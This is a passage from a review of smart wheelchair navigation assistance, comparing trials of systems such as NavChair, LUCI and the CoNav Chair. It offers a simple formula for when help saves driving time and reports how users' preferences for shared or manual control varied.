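Driving times with and without assistance often can't be compared for the people these chairs are meant for. Simpson and colleagues define NavChair's target users as people who can't operate a powered chair without navigation assistance, so they have no unassisted time. The woman in Rome who kept pushing against the door frame had no unassisted time for that door, so getting through it at all is an improvement for her, and an extra three seconds hardly matters.

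The best result for such a person is being able to drive at all. In its developers' tests, the collaborative wheelchair assistant, which follows recorded paths, enabled all five participants with cerebral palsy or brain injury to drive independently. Others had judged them unable to use a powered chair, and none could drive one independently beforehand. All 30 patients in Rome also finished their course. These gains are larger than any in the table, although the groups are small or lack an unaided comparison at the difficult spots.

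People who can drive, but with difficulty, fall between this group and the expert drivers, and the evidence about them is limited. Li, Chen and Wang reported that help made driving smoother and collisions less likely among people aged 75 to 84 who had trouble moving but no cognitive impairment. Leblong and colleagues summarise several other small studies. In one, by Boucher and colleagues, help cut collisions by more than 60 percent, but 8 of the 17 participants were healthy. In another, by How and colleagues, five older people with moderate cognitive impairment tried an anti-collision system. They accepted the chair well and their mental workload did not rise, but five people are too few to show how often the system would prevent an accident.

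Leblong and colleagues intend their next trial to include people whom clinicians do not currently allow a powered chair because of safety or driving difficulties. The trials with the best comparisons have so far excluded these drivers, although some trials without a comparison have included them.

More help does not suit every impaired driver either. REACT, the deflecting algorithm added to LUCI, reduced safety incidents for the sip-and-puff driver but not for the man with impaired vision.

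### Skill, load and difficulty

Leblong and colleagues' participants were both skilled and impaired. They had serious neurological conditions, and two had lost part of their field of vision or neglected one side of it, but they drove well enough to use their chairs every day. Help made them safer on the hardest circuit and slightly slower.

A simple calculation suggests a better way to divide the cases. Let s be the time that help adds to a lap, p the number of collisions it prevents per lap, and T the time it takes to recover from one. Help saves time when

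p × T > s

If help adds 6 seconds to each lap (s) and saves 12 seconds for each collision it prevents (T), both invented values, it saves time overall when it prevents more than one collision every two laps. An attentive driver who would collide once in 20 laps without help loses 5.4 seconds a lap with it. The same driver, when distracted, would collide twice in five laps and loses 1.2 seconds a lap. If they then switched from a joystick to a sip-and-puff device and would collide once a lap, help would save them 6 seconds a lap. Their skill would be the same, but the new device would have raised p, the number of collisions per lap that help prevents.

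The formula counts collisions only as lost time. That is reasonable for a bump against a plastic wall, but hitting someone's shins can injure them, so the formula understates the benefit of help. It also omits the time that hesitant drivers save when the software sets the pace, as it does on the CoNav Chair.

Several of the trials show p varying with the circumstances:

- **Input device.** Ezeh and colleagues' able-bodied drivers gained little from help with a joystick and far more with sip-and-puff.
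- **Course.** Leblong and colleagues' 23 drivers had 46 unassisted collisions on the hardest circuit and only one on the middle circuit, where help had almost nothing to prevent.
- **Familiarity.** The same drivers had 15 unassisted collisions on the easiest circuit, possibly because they drove it first, in a chair that wasn't theirs.

Attention probably belongs on this list too, but none of these trials isolated its effect. That would require the same people to drive with and without a second task, on an easy and a hard course, and with and without help, which makes eight conditions per person.

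Preferences also depend on more than skill. Fifteen of the CoNav Chair's 21 participants liked shared control best and six preferred manual, and those who had used a joystick or a wheelchair before were more likely to choose manual. This seems to fit the NavChair team's rule. But SmartWheeler's volunteers, none of whom had driven it before, also leaned slightly towards manual control, mainly because manual was faster.

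Their comments are more useful than their ratings. They resented being slowed on easy stretches while driving forward, where they could see well. They welcomed being slowed when reversing, because the change of speed gave them an idea of how far they were from obstacles they couldn't easily see. The same person wanted different amounts of help a few minutes apart, which a setting chosen once at the fitting can't provide. A chair could slow its user near obstacles when reversing and interfere much less when driving forward on open floor.
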